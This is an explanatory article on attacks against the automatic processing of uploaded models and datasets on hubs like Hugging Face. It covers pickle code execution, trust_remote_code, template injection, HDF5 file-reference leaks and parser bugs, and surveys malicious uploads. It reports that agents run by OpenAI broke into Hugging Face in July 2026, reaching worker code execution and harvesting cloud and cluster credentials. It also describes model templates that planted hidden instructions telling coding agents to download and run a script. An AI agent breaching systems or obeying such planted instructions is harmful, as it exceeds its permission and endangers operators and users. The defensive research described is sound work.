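# How AI agents could exploit the automatic processing of uploads in machine learning infrastructure

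## What happens to a model or dataset after it is uploaded?

A hub is a public site where people upload and download machine learning models and datasets. On Hugging Face, the best-known hub, anyone with an account can create a repository, which is a folder that keeps past versions of its files. A repository can hold a model's weights, a collection of text or images, or a small demonstration app. Engineers call any file or bundle that people upload or install this way an artifact. Artifacts also include software packages and container images, which are packaged file systems used to start isolated program environments.

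The hub's servers automatically scan a new artifact's files for malware, convert them to other formats, compute statistics and prepare a preview. Automatic ingestion here means everything a service does to an artifact without human review. It makes a hub pleasant to use, but it also means that a company's servers constantly open files from strangers, any of whom could have built a file to attack the program that reads it.

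### From upload to preview

Suppose a student uploads 40,000 restaurant reviews as a few CSV files (plain-text tables), with a README that describes them. The repository runs on Git, the version-control system programmers use for source code. Git handles very large files poorly because a full copy of a repository includes every earlier version of every file. According to Hugging Face's *Xet*, the repository therefore keeps only small pointer files for the large ones, and the data is stored remotely.

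Every change that the student saves is a commit, and every commit triggers a malware scan, according to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*. The scanner is ClamAV, an open-source antivirus engine. Cisco provides an updated version and scans every public file on the site, whether or not the file belongs to a model. The result appears as a badge beside the file. A scan can take a few minutes, and a file with no badge may still be waiting, or its scan may have failed. Files are already on the site while they wait to be scanned. If the scanner flags a file, visitors see a warning and Hugging Face advises the owner to remove it.

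Another check scans pickle files, which store objects in Python's built-in format and can call functions when a program reads them. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* describes how the check lists the outside code a pickle file would import, without running any of it, and highlights suspicious entries. Hugging Face maintains its lists of safe and unsafe imports on a best-effort basis and warns users that the method is "not 100% foolproof". The check doesn't apply to the student's CSV files because they aren't pickle files.

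A separate service, the dataset viewer, produces the preview. According to Hugging Face's *Developer guide* for that service, the hub notifies the viewer every time someone creates, updates or deletes a dataset. The viewer erases its stored results after a deletion, but after a creation or an update it adds a job to a queue, and a server process called a worker takes the job and runs it.

What the worker then does depends on the kind of job, and Hugging Face's *Server infrastructure* lists three:

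- One job works out how the dataset divides into subsets and splits (a split is a portion set aside for training, say, or for testing) and creates a new job for every split it finds.
- Another reads the first 100 rows of a split.
- The heaviest downloads the dataset, converts it to Parquet and publishes the result on the hub. Parquet is a table format that stores values column by column, so that a program can search one column without reading the others.

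For datasets in other formats, the conversion covers the first 5 gigabytes, according to Hugging Face's *Data Studio*.

To do any of this, the worker has to open the files, and it needs a parser for each format, which is code that turns the file into data a program can use. The student's reviews need only a CSV parser, but other people upload JSON, images and sound. For images and sound, the worker also writes out separate files for the web page to display. The uploader supplies part of the instructions for handling the data as well, because a short configuration block at the top of the README can specify which files the viewer should show and which split each belongs to.

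After the conversion, a bot account puts the Parquet files into a separate branch of the student's repository and opens a discussion there. Hugging Face's *[bot] Conversion to Parquet* is one such notice. For many uploaders, it must be the first sign that a machine has read their data. The bot updates datasets often, and the activity list on its profile page, Hugging Face's *Parquet-converter (BOT)*, has shown three in a row that it had updated less than a minute earlier.

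The remaining results go into a cache, here a database of precomputed responses. A visitor who opens the dataset's page immediately gets the first rows from the cache, while the service computes search results and later rows on demand. Other programs can fetch the same rows through a public interface. According to Hugging Face's *Quickstart*, they need an account only for gated datasets, whose owners restrict who may download them.

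Hugging Face's descriptions of the queue and the workers are a better guide to the pipeline's general design than to its present settings. The company wrote them before July 2026, when agents run by OpenAI attacked it, and has since changed parts of the pipeline. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) recounts the attack. An agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a command line, over many steps towards a goal.

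### The same path for a model

A model goes through the same storage and first scans, then through additional scans, because model files are the most obvious place to hide malicious code. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* describes one of these, from the software company JFrog. Code inside a file of model weights is fairly common and often harmless, so JFrog's scanner parses any code it finds to check whether it is dangerous. The security company Protect AI also scans the hub's models with its own scanner. Since October 2025, the site has also shown results from VirusTotal (2025), a malware-analysis service, so users can see several assessments of a file before downloading it.

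The scanners do not always give the same result. JFrog tells its customers in *Detecting Malicious AI Models* that Hugging Face can mark a model as dangerous when JFrog's product does not, and vice versa.

The hub also builds a page for each model from what the uploader provides, though no step corresponds exactly to the Parquet conversion. It reads the metadata on the model's description page, such as task and language. If the repository contains logs from TensorBoard, a tool for tracking training, Hugging Face adds charts of them. An owner can also add a widget that lets visitors try the model in the browser, which requires a server to load and run the weights.

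### Why nobody checks first

Hugging Face's *Dataset viewer* explains why datasets are processed early. Large datasets are slow and costly to prepare, and a user who wants to look at a few rows, search for a word or see how the values are distributed does not want to wait or download the whole dataset. Preparing the answers beforehand lets the service return them instantly. Converting datasets to a common table format also lets the same few lines of code work on all of them. Running safety checks early is more urgent, because a warning is of little use to people who have already downloaded the file.

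People could not review uploads to Hugging Face as fast as they arrive. The hub now holds more than 3 million public models, 1 million datasets and 1.5 million demonstration apps, according to *Hugging Face 开源生态报告* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news account of the company's autumn report. The counter on Hugging Face's *Models* page stood at 3,192,960 that autumn. Users created about 2 million new repositories in the first ten months of 2026, or roughly 6,600 a day. Even at ten minutes each, which is too short to read a file of several gigabytes, looking through one day's new repositories would take about 1,100 hours, or the full working day of nearly 140 people.

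Existing repositories also add to the load, because every commit needs a fresh scan. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* reports that the company had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories by April 2025, or about three versions per repository. A reviewer who approved the first version of a model would have to check every later version too, since an update can make a harmless model harmful.

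Hugging Face did put people in the loop in one place, and it shows how awkward this is. Some datasets came with a loading script, a small Python program by the uploader that told other software how to read the data, and the dataset viewer used to support them. Staff then switched the viewer off for such datasets because, as one of them wrote in the forum thread *Dataset repo requires arbitrary Python code execution*, "some people were abusing it". They offered exceptions for datasets with more than 100 likes or downloads, which was a practical test to apply but weak evidence that a program is safe to run. Uploaders then asked for exceptions one by one, while staff steered them towards plain data files. One uploader complained that they didn't have much publicity and had hoped to gain some from the preview.

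### Package servers and scanners

Package servers can also handle uploaded models. These are internal servers that many organisations use to fetch software from public sources, keep copies and distribute them to their own machines. This saves bandwidth and gives the security team one place to apply rules. Artifactory, a widely used package server made by JFrog, has been able to fetch and keep models from Hugging Face since 2023. A model that a stranger uploads to the public hub can therefore end up on a company's internal server because one employee's program requested it by name.

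Malware scanners exist to open files from strangers. JFrog's Xray handles nine kinds of model file, including pickle, and scans public models every few hours. Each kind needs a parser, which has to handle files that may have been designed to break it. A scanner can examine a file without running the code inside, as the pickle check does, and this removes much of the danger. But a bug in the scanner's own parser can still be enough to cause harm.

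### What a worker has that an uploader lacks

The uploader controls every byte of the file, and the worker that reads it runs with privileged access inside the company's systems. If the file can make the worker do something the company did not intend, for example through a parser flaw or a format that allows code, the uploader can use some of the worker's privileges without permission.

Those powers usually include credentials. A credential is a password, key or token that proves to a system who is asking. A worker for the dataset viewer needs some simply to do its job: it has to collect jobs from one database, save results in another and put image files into cloud storage. The settings that Hugging Face documents for the code its services and workers share include

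- a token for reading gated datasets,
- addresses for the queue and cache databases,
- a pair of keys for cloud storage, and
- a private key for signing links to stored files.

The token needs only read permission, which is a sensible limit. The list shows the kinds of secrets kept near the parser, but not which ones any one worker held in production, because it covers several services and most of the secrets are blank by default. The viewer also handles private datasets for paying customers, so the service as a whole needs access to data that ordinary visitors cannot see.

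The other advantage of running code on a worker is network access. An outsider can reach a hub only through its public pages and interfaces, while a worker runs behind them. Hugging Face runs its dataset viewer's workers on a cluster, a group of machines managed as one. Software on one machine in a cluster can often contact services on the others that accept no connections from the internet. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) calls the data-processing pipeline the place where AI platforms are "uniquely exposed" and reports that the July intruders went from running code on a worker to collecting cloud and cluster credentials.

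Operators usually guard against malicious uploads by processing them in a sandbox, an environment meant to keep the code inside it away from other systems. The sandbox can't be completely sealed, because the worker processing the file has to receive it and deliver the results. Each connection it uses to do this is also a possible way out. The damage a malicious file can do therefore depends heavily on how many connections and credentials the worker can reach.

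The uploader can also be an AI agent, and the queue processes an agent's dataset like any other. Hugging Face publishes a command-line tool and other integrations meant for agents, and people already upload records of their agents' work for the site to display.

### How this differs from data poisoning

Data poisoning is a different problem involving malicious datasets. An attacker plants examples in a dataset so that a model trained on them learns something harmful. A poisoned version of the student's reviews might teach a model to rate one restaurant chain highly whatever customers wrote about it. Every file in that dataset could be well formed, and a worker could open it, convert it and display it publicly without trouble. The harm would come weeks later, if someone trained a model on the dataset and put the model to use.

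An attack on automatic ingestion does not require a model or any training. The harm happens when a program opens the uploaded file, and the victim is whoever owns the machine running that program. The examples in a dataset could be nonsense, because nobody has to train on them or even want them. To defend against poisoning, a defender examines what the examples would teach a model, but to defend against a malicious file, the defender has to examine the parser and what the worker running it can reach if the parser fails.

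## How can reading a file run code or leak secrets?

To read the student's restaurant reviews, the parser does little more than find the commas and line breaks and copy whatever is between them. Files in other formats may contain instructions for the program to carry out, come with a script for it to run, or refer to further files for it to fetch. Engineers mostly added these features for colleagues who trusted one another. But on a hub the file comes from a stranger, who may be able to use the same features to run code on the machine that opens it (remote code execution) or to obtain data that nobody uploaded.

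### Pickle files are small programs

A running program holds its data as objects, such as a date, a table or a neural network. To save an object, the program converts it into a sequence of bytes. Deserialization is the reverse step, rebuilding the object from the stored file. Python's built-in format for this is pickle, and the official documentation, Python's *pickle*, includes the warning "Only unpickle data you trust."

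The reason for the warning is that a pickle file is a list of instructions. Python carries them out one by one and keeps intermediate results on a stack, a pile that instructions add to and take from. Suppose someone saves the date 5 December 2026. Python packs a date into four bytes, two for the year and one each for the month and the day. To rebuild the date, Python follows the file's instructions to

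1. look up the name `date` in the module `datetime` and put what it finds on the stack,
2. put the bytes 7, 234, 12 and 5 on the stack (the year is 7 × 256 + 234 = 2026),
3. call the item from step 1 with those bytes as its input and put the result on the stack, and
4. stop and return whatever is on top, which is now a finished date.

Step 3 is the function call. The file contains no code for handling dates, only a function's name and an input, and the copy of Python that opens the file supplies the function. The format doesn't limit the name to functions that handle dates, or even to ones that build objects. Unless a programmer has restricted the lookup, Python will import any function named in the file and call it with any input given there, with the privileges of whoever opened the file. The call happens while the file is loading, so inspecting the finished object afterwards is too late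 to prevent it.

Pickle was designed this way so that it could store almost any Python object. The author of a class can choose which function rebuilds its objects. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a machine learning library whose tensors (tables of numbers, here a model's weights) are rebuilt by a function that reads them from a separate file. This is convenient for researchers who save a half-trained model and reload it later, but it assumes that whoever loads a file trusts whoever made it. A hub can't assume that about the files its users upload.

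Python's documentation suggests partial fixes. A programmer can replace the lookup in step 1 with one that accepts only a short list of harmless classes. A program can also check a file's cryptographic signature before loading it. This shows whether anyone has tampered with the file since its author signed it, but doesn't help if the author is the attacker. A more thorough fix is to use a format that can't call functions.

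### Safetensors holds numbers and a description

Hugging Face released such a format, safetensors, in September 2022. According to the documentation for its reader, *Crate safetensors* on docs.rs, a file begins with 8 bytes that give the length of a description. The description follows in JSON, a common text format for structured data, and the rest of the file is raw numbers.

Take a table called `weight` with 2 rows and 3 columns of 32-bit numbers. Its description looks like this:

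`{"weight":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[2,3],"data_offsets":[0,24]}}`

`F32` means 32-bit numbers, which take 4 bytes each. The table has six of them, so the data takes 24 bytes, from position 0 to position 24. The description is 62 characters long, or 64 with two spaces of padding, which the format allows. The whole file is therefore 8 + 64 + 24 = 96 bytes. Real files work the same way. Hugging Face's *Metadata Parsing* shows an entry in the file for GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, for 768 such numbers, with start and end positions 3,072 bytes apart.

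To load the table, a program reads the length, the description and then the numbers. It never looks up a function, because the format has no way to specify one. A program can also fetch the description without downloading gigabytes of weights, and Hugging Face uses this to display information about models on its site.

Safetensors removes the function call from the weights, but a model consists of more than weights. When a user loads one with Transformers, Hugging Face's main library for running models, the library downloads a configuration along with the weights, as Hugging Face's *Loading models* explains. The repository may also contain templates and Python code, which carry their own risks. It may even contain pickles. The makers of Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 released them in safetensors, but Kellas and colleagues found adapted versions that came with an extra pickle file recording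 the adaptation settings.

### How common pickle still is

Kellas and colleagues found that in March 2025, 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month contained a pickle model. Of the 100 most downloaded models, 29 came only as pickles. *PickleFuzzer* (2026) cites a rise in monthly downloads of repositories with pickles from 500 million to 2.1 billion over the two years to March 2025.

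The download figures probably overstate the danger. About 1.7 billion of the 2.1 billion downloads were from repositories that also offered a safetensors version, which Transformers loads when available. Many leading language models now use safetensors by default, according to *CryptoTensors* (2025).

A newer count is much more favorable to safetensors. Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DITTO*, found pickle files in 929 (9.3%) of 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. One of those files, from OpenAI, had 7.2 million downloads a month. The difference from the earlier study's 45% does not measure a one-year decline, because that study counted popular repositories of every age, and old models stay popular for a long time. The two figures are consistent with most new projects avoiding pickle while many older projects that rely on it remain in use.

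Attackers choose the format of the files they upload, so a service that opens pickles unsafely is exposed even if only one upload in a million is a pickle.

### Why a list of forbidden functions stays incomplete

Hugging Face's pickle check relies partly on a list of dangerous functions. Such a list catches careless attackers, and it is cheap to use.

To be complete, though, the list would need every function that can do harm. A pickle may refer to anything importable on the machine that loads it, including functions from any extra libraries installed there. Programmers publish new libraries and versions every day, and the maker of a scanner can't know which of them a given user has. Some functions are harmful only with certain inputs, or pass their input to a second function that does the damage, so the list would also need every function that could lead to a dangerous one. No procedure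 can determine whether a function could do so for every program, for the reasons Alan Turing gave in 1936 when he showed that no program can predict whether every other program will stop.

A longer list also causes more false alarms. Qin and colleagues point out that the same function can be part of a harmless model in one file and an attack in another, so its name alone doesn't show whether a file is dangerous. Some models in the YOLO family, which find objects in pictures, use potentially harmful functions to rebuild one of their components. In the same study, PickleScan, the scanner that Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless models, or one in four. About a third of the recent pickle files with a result on Hugging Face had the label "caution", and few people will stop to investigate a warning that common.

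Qin and colleagues built a scanner, DITTO, that tries to determine what a file does with each function. It follows the file's instructions step by step without carrying out the sensitive ones, records how the file uses what it imports, and passes the relevant parts to an automated analysis. In a test on 959 harmless and 92 malicious models, it missed no attacks and raised false alarms on 0.7% of the harmless files. The researchers assembled the test set themselves, partly from attacks they already understood, so the perfect detection rate may not last once attackers design files to evade DITTO. Still, the low false alarm rate suggests that many of the false alarms are avoidable.

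The alternative is to permit only the functions on a list and reject everything else, including unknown functions. PyTorch, the most widely used library for building neural networks, now does this by default with a loader called the weights-only unpickler. But the loader also rejects harmless models that need a function not on its list. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickles, and 219 of them (15.4%) had a model that the loader would reject. Some libraries deal with this by switching the loader off, including flair, a text-analysis library with one model that has been downloaded more than a million times.

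### PickleBall writes a separate list for each library

Before anyone opens a model, PickleBall, a tool that Kellas and colleagues built, analyzes the source code of the library that made the model. That code shows which functions are needed to rebuild the model's parts, and a benign model needs no others.

PickleBall begins with the class that the finished model should belong to. If the class has its own rebuilding function, PickleBall adds that function to the list and then examines the types of the function's inputs. Otherwise, it adds the class itself and then examines its subclasses and the types of its components. It repeats this for each new class until none are left. The result is two lists, one of the names a file may import and one of the functions it may call. For the 16 libraries in the study, the first list had between 767 and 1,816 names, and the second had at most 64.

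A modified version of Python's pickle reader then enforces the lists. If a file imports something that isn't on them, the reader substitutes a dummy object and raises an error only if the program later tries to use it. This is useful because many models contain leftovers from training, such as optimiser details, that aren't needed to run them.

The researchers tested PickleBall, PyTorch's loader and two scanners on 252 harmless and 84 malicious models. ModelScan checks names against a forbidden list. ModelTracer loads the file and monitors what happens, which is risky if the file is malicious.

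| Tool | Harmless models accepted (of 252) | Malicious models stopped (of 84) |
|---|---|---|
| PickleBall | 201 (79.8%) | 84 (100%) |
| PyTorch's weights-only unpickler | 157 (62.3%) | 84 (100%) |
| ModelScan | 236 (93.7%) | 75 (89.3%) |
| ModelTracer | 252 (100%) | 44 (52.4%) |

The lists of permitted functions stopped every attack but also turned away many honest users. The scanners turned away fewer honest users but missed some attacks. Five of the nine malicious models that ModelScan missed used functions that weren't on its list of dangerous ones.

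PickleBall rejected 51 harmless models, mostly because of inconsistent naming: 44 belonged to two versions of YOLO, whose files refer to the same component by different names. It loaded 182 of the 189 models from the other libraries. It took a median of 14 seconds to write the lists for a library and added under 2% to the typical loading time. But the researchers had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries by hand before the analysis would work, which few users would do.

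PickleBall blocked all 84 malicious models in the test, but existing scanners had found 82 of them on Hugging Face, and the researchers built the other two. The test therefore included few attackers who had adapted to defences and none who had adapted to PickleBall. An attacker might still be able to do harm by combining functions that PickleBall permits. Kellas and colleagues knew of no such attack but left the question open.

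### Repositories that bring their own code

A model's weights are useless without a program that does the right arithmetic with them. For common designs, the Transformers library already includes that program, and a configuration file only has to specify details such as the number of layers. The library has no code for a newly invented kind of layer, so the research group that invents one uploads Python code with the weights, as DeepSeek did with R1. Otherwise, every user would have to write the layer's code from a description in a paper.

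Python then runs the stranger's code with all the privileges of the person loading the model. The feature is meant to run code, so an attacker doesn't have to hide anything in a data format. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, found custom code in 36,697 of 2,107,935 Hugging Face repositories, or 1.74%. Users were creating thousands of these repositories a month in 2025, with a peak of 4,898 in April.

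Transformers runs such code only if the user sets an option called `trust_remote_code`. This safeguard depends on people reading the code before they agree. Many probably don't, since the code may be long and the model won't work unless they agree. On a server that processes uploads automatically, the operator chooses this setting once, and it applies to every file that arrives afterwards.

Scanners offer little help in finding malicious code that runs when a model loads. Siddiq and colleagues ran four of them, including ClamAV and PickleScan, on repositories with custom code, and none reported anything in the loading code. Most of that code may have been harmless, but the tools mainly examine weight files, so a clean result is weak evidence that a repository's scripts are safe.

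A request for permission can also come too late. CERT Coordination Center's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026) describes a flaw in versions 4.49.0 to 5.8.1. One part of the library downloaded a repository's code and saved it to disk before asking the user for consent, so the code stayed there even if the user refused. The library did not run the code at that point, but a later, approved load might do so. The programmers had assumed that only running code needs permission. The fix is to ask before downloading, as other parts of Transformers already did. No patch was available when CERT, which publishes warnings about software flaws, released its note on 1 September 2026.

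The loading scripts that led Hugging Face to switch off some dataset previews posed the same problem. Version 4.0 of its datasets library removed support for them, which was possible because most datasets fit into a few standard formats. A new model design often can't be reduced to a table, so the equivalent fix for models is to add the design to the model library, where maintainers can review the code. That takes time, and researchers like to publish on the day their model is ready.

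In the meantime, users can at least pin the version they use. A repository's owner, or someone who has stolen the owner's password, can change what a version name such as "main" refers to. *B615*, a rule in the Python security checker Bandit, therefore recommends requesting an exact commit, whose contents can't change. A company that has reviewed the code then knows it will run the same code tomorrow, but pinning doesn't make unreviewed code safe.

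### Configuration text that becomes a template

A template is a text with gaps that a program called a template engine fills in. A shop might use one letter for all its customers, with gaps for the name and order number. People who write templates also want to repeat a line for every item in an order or leave out a paragraph when it doesn't apply, so most template languages have loops, conditions and calculations. Many can also call functions in the program that uses them.

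This is safe as long as the programmer writes the template and strangers supply only the values. If a customer enters a sum in the template's notation as their name, the engine prints it in the letter exactly as typed. Template injection happens when a program treats the stranger's text as part of the template, so the engine works out the sum and prints the answer. The sum is harmless, but the customer can now write code that runs on the shop's computer, and with many engines that code can do much more than arithmetic.

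Machine learning files offer many chances to make this mistake. Many language models come with a template that arranges a conversation into the single text the model reads. These templates are usually written for Jinja, a popular Python template engine. Configuration files look like plain settings, so a programmer can easily forget that one of the settings ends up in a template engine. Hugging Face named a template injection in a dataset's configuration as one of the ways into its systems in July 2026.

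Most template engines do not protect against hostile templates. *An Assessment of the Overlooked Dangers of Template Engines* (2024) examined 34 engines for eight programming languages and found that only ten had any security features. Five of those ten had a sandbox.

Jinja is one template engine that offers a sandbox, which a company might use to let employees write their own email templates for an internal reporting system. The sandbox intercepts a template's attempts to call functions or access objects' attributes and blocks those it classifies as unsafe. Jinja's *Sandbox* warns that the sandbox alone isn't enough. A programmer should pass in only the data the template needs, because the template could use any powerful function attached to an object it receives. The program should also limit memory and processor time, since a short template can produce an enormous amount of text.

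The simplest fix is to keep uploaded text out of the template engine. A program can use a setting that names a file or a column as a plain value, without rendering it as a template. When people upload the templates themselves, as with conversation templates, the service needs the sandbox and the precautions that go with it.

### Files that point to other files

An attacker can also steal data with a file that doesn't run any code. HDF5 is a format for large scientific tables, and Keras, another library for neural networks, stores weights in it. An HDF5 file can give the location of another file that holds its numbers, and the program reading it fetches them from there. This lets a laboratory split terabytes of measurements over several disks, or two projects share one copy.

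On the laboratory's computer, the location points to the measurements, but on a hub's server it points to whatever the server keeps in that place, which might be a file of passwords. The parser opens that file with the server's permissions, so it can read it even though the uploader could not do so directly. The format's designers could reasonably assume that whoever wrote the location was allowed to read what is there, but this is no longer true when a server opens files from strangers.

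According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-1669* (2026), Keras followed such references while loading weights, so the contents of a local file ended up among the model's weights. Anyone who could run the model or save it again could recover those contents. NVD's *CVE-2026-1669 Detail*, in the US government's database of software flaws, lists versions 3.0.0 to 3.13.1 as affected. Keras's "safe mode" covers only the rebuilding of objects, so users who had switched it on were still exposed when they loaded weights.

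The first fix was incomplete. HDF5 can refer to outside data in more than one way, and according to the security company Rapid7, the new check missed one of them. Keras versions 3.12.2 and 3.14.1 fixed the remaining problem. Lists of forbidden functions have a similar weakness, because programmers have to anticipate every case. A parser is safer if it accepts only numbers stored in the uploaded file itself, and few shared models need to read anything else from the computer that loads them.

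On a server, a leak of this kind can be as serious as letting an attacker run code, because many programs keep passwords and keys in local files or settings. According to the security company Elastic, the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face used an HDF5 file to leak such secrets.

### Memory errors in fast parsers

A format with no dangerous features can still be dangerous to read if the parser has a bug. Python is slow at unpacking pictures, sound and compressed tables, so Python libraries pass this work to code written in C or C++. These languages are fast partly because they don't check automatically that a program stays within the memory it has reserved. Programmers have to write these checks themselves, and can easily forget one.

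A picture file might list its size as 100 by 100 pixels but contain 20,000 pixels. The parser reserves memory for 10,000. If it then copies until the file ends, the second half overwrites whatever the program kept in neighbouring memory. This usually crashes the program, but an attacker who knows the program well may be able to choose the extra data to change what the program does next, in the worst case making it run the attacker's code. If the file instead lists a size larger than its real one and the parser relies on it, the parser may return neighbouring memory as part of the picture, including any password stored there.

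Both errors happen when a program trusts a size written in the file. In September 2023, Google fixed one such error in libwebp, the standard library for WebP images, after attackers had already begun exploiting it. The error affected the Chrome browser and also Pillow, the library most Python programs use to open images, because Pillow came with its own copy of libwebp. Any service that used Pillow to make previews of uploaded images had to update too.

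The most direct fix is to compare every stated size with the space available before copying anything. Developers also test parsers with millions of malformed files (fuzzing) to find missing checks before attackers do. A longer-term fix is to write parsers in a language that does these checks automatically, such as Rust. The safetensors reader is written in Rust, and its source code on docs.rs lists the errors that make it reject a file. For example, it rejects the 2 by 3 table if the stated positions don't leave exactly 24 bytes for the six numbers, and it rejects any description larger than 100 megabytes.

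## Which malicious uploads were found, and whom did they target?

Most of the malicious uploads that researchers have found on Hugging Face targeted people who download models. Such an upload does no harm until somebody chooses it from several million others, so the attacker has to give people a reason to pick it. A few uploads targeted the servers that Hugging Face uses to convert, run and preview files. Nobody had to choose these uploads, because the servers opened them as part of that processing. The publicly known examples are mainly demonstrations by security researchers, but they are a better guide to what AI agents did in 2026 than the uploads aimed at people who download models.

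### The first finds were mostly tests

In February 2024, about 100 models on Hugging Face contained harmful code, according to JFrog's *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor*. JFrog's scanner checked every new model several times a day, focusing on formats that can run code when loaded. *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, adds that 95% of the flagged models used PyTorch, which stored models as compressed pickle files, and the rest used Keras.

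JFrog described one of them, goober2, in detail. Loading this model opened a reverse shell, a connection from the victim's computer to a remote server that let whoever ran the server type commands on the computer. The server's address belonged to KREONET, a South Korean research network, so JFrog suspected that researchers had made the model. After goober2 disappeared from the site, JFrog found more models with the same code but different addresses. One of them had a warning in its description not to download it.

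To find out what the server's owner wanted, JFrog set up a honeypot, a decoy computer made to look like a worthwhile target, with fake passwords and the programs a data scientist would use. The honeypot connected to the server, but nobody typed a command, and the connection broke off after a day. JFrog still blamed the models' makers, because a test doesn't require connecting strangers' computers to a real server. Users had also reported another model from the same group as dangerous, and Hugging Face blocked it. JFrog took the reports as a sign that the model had victims.

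JFrog wrote that its count of 100 models excluded false positives, but the count still included tests, since these do run code. The same article says most of the code came from researchers and bug hunters who wanted to show that they could run something, and one of its examples just opens the calculator on a Mac. According to *Hugging Face, the GitHub of AI, hosted code that backdoored user devices*, TNN Support's copy of an Ars Technica article, JFrog told a reporter that 10 of the models were "truly malicious". About nine in ten were therefore tests or pranks. JFrog had also put its own test model on the site.

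*Models Are Codes* (2024) reports a broader academic scan from later that year, which found 91 malicious models among more than 705,000 (about one in 7,700) and malicious loading scripts in 9 of 176,000 datasets (about one in 20,000). Some of these uploads opened reverse shells, and others stole credentials or gathered information about the victim's system. Some were probably tests as well.

In February 2025, the security company ReversingLabs described two more models that opened a reverse shell. Hugging Face's pickle check had not flagged them. The check first tested whether a file was intact, and if the file was damaged, it stopped with an error without looking for dangerous functions. But Python carries out a pickle's instructions as it reads them, so any instructions before the damage run before loading fails. ReversingLabs confirmed this with a harmless damaged file of its own, which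 wrote a line of text to disk before it failed.

ReversingLabs thought these two models also looked like tests, because their makers hadn't tried to imitate a popular model. One repository's name was a long row of zeros, which would attract few data scientists. ReversingLabs reported both models on 20 January. Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours and changed the scanner to recognise threats in damaged files.

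### Password thieves and crypto-miners in 2026

The best-documented uploads of 2026 were real attacks. On 7 May, the security company HiddenLayer found malicious code in a repository that had reached the top of Hugging Face's list of trending projects. Its uploader had copied the description of OpenAI's Privacy Filter almost word for word. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) notes that the fake description differed in telling visitors to download the whole repository and run a script from it.

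The script printed fake training results to look like a program preparing a model while it downloaded a second program from the internet. On Windows computers, the second program sent the attacker saved passwords, browser cookies, Discord accounts, cryptocurrency wallets and screenshots. On Macs and Linux machines, the attack failed silently. HiddenLayer advised anyone who had run the script on Windows to wipe the computer and change every password stored on it.

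The fake Privacy Filter repository had gained about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer thinks the attacker almost certainly inflated both numbers. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names that fit one of two patterns, such as a first name, a surname and three digits. Some of the accounts that liked it also followed another user, who had uploaded six repositories with a nearly identical script on 24 April and named them after DeepSeek, Qwen and other well-known models. Hugging Face removed the fake Privacy Filter after HiddenLayer reported it.

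The company Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories from seven accounts, according to Antipov (2026) in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*. Most people would have taken them for small test versions of Qwen2, a Chinese language model. The campaign began in September and targeted owners of servers with powerful graphics cards who used Xinference and GPUStack, two popular programs for running models.

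The attack relied on `trust_remote_code`, an option that allows Python code supplied with a model to run. If the user had enabled it, the attacker's code ran before the model loaded. The most popular of the repositories, with 28,412 downloads by 28 October, contained no model. Its script installed a cryptocurrency miner, disguised it as part of the operating system, and restarted it whenever someone stopped it. The script also deleted miners that other attackers had installed, and some versions opened a reverse shell.

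Pluto Security discovered the first wave because the attacker had accidentally left backup files in a test account. Hugging Face and ModelScope, a Chinese hub, deleted the accounts, but 19 new repositories appeared within days. The attacker later published a version that could break out of a container (the isolated environment in which a server runs a program) and take over the server itself. Hugging Face had added scanners from Protect AI and JFrog since the early finds, but they looked for known malware and dangerous file formats and detected none of this behaviour.

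Pluto Security estimated that the attacker's main wallet had received only about $5,000. Pluto also saw nine machines, apparently from one cluster, start mining at the same moment and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator had noticed. If they were in one cluster, a single decision to load the model was probably enough to infect all nine.

Another pair of attackers used the conversation templates that come with language models. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, describes a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on 26 November. The scan found five malicious models in GGUF, the usual format for running a language model on one's own computer. Many programs that run GGUF models process the template in a restricted engine so that it can't take over the computer. The attackers didn't need to escape this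 engine, because a template is allowed to add text to the conversation that the user doesn't see.

In three of the models, the template contained a false system instruction for coding agents. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) explains that when the user typed "What is", the instruction told the agent to download and run a script. In the other two, the template made the model start every answer with a command for the user to copy. The command would start a program hidden in the model file, giving the attacker remote control of a Windows computer. The attacker uploaded these two models before changing their templates on 26 November. Anyone who downloaded them before that date received the hidden program without the command to start it.

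The five models were downloaded 2,428 times in total, and the two with the hidden program accounted for 1,946 of those downloads. Hugging Face had blocked all five by 29 November, according to *Hugging Face sperrt fünf KI-Modelle mit versteckten Befehlen für Schadsoftware* (Dobler, 2026).

Some victims may never have heard of Hugging Face. TechRepublic's *Hugging Face Repositories Abused in New Android Malware Campaign* (2026) reports that attackers stored thousands of variants of an Android trojan there and spread it through fake security apps. Bitdefender, the antivirus company that discovered the campaign, believes the attackers chose Hugging Face because people and security software trust it.

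None of these attacks depended on pickle. The false Privacy Filter, the miners, the Android trojan and the hidden instructions to coding agents would have worked just as well if every model had been in safetensors. Only the program inside the two GGUF models would have had to be hidden elsewhere, because the safetensors reader rejects files that contain unexplained data. Some attackers do still use pickle, and Rapid7 has found pickle models on Hugging Face that install remote-control trojans. But a company that has protected itself against malicious pickle files is still exposed to the scripts and templates that come with models.

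### What the counts leave out

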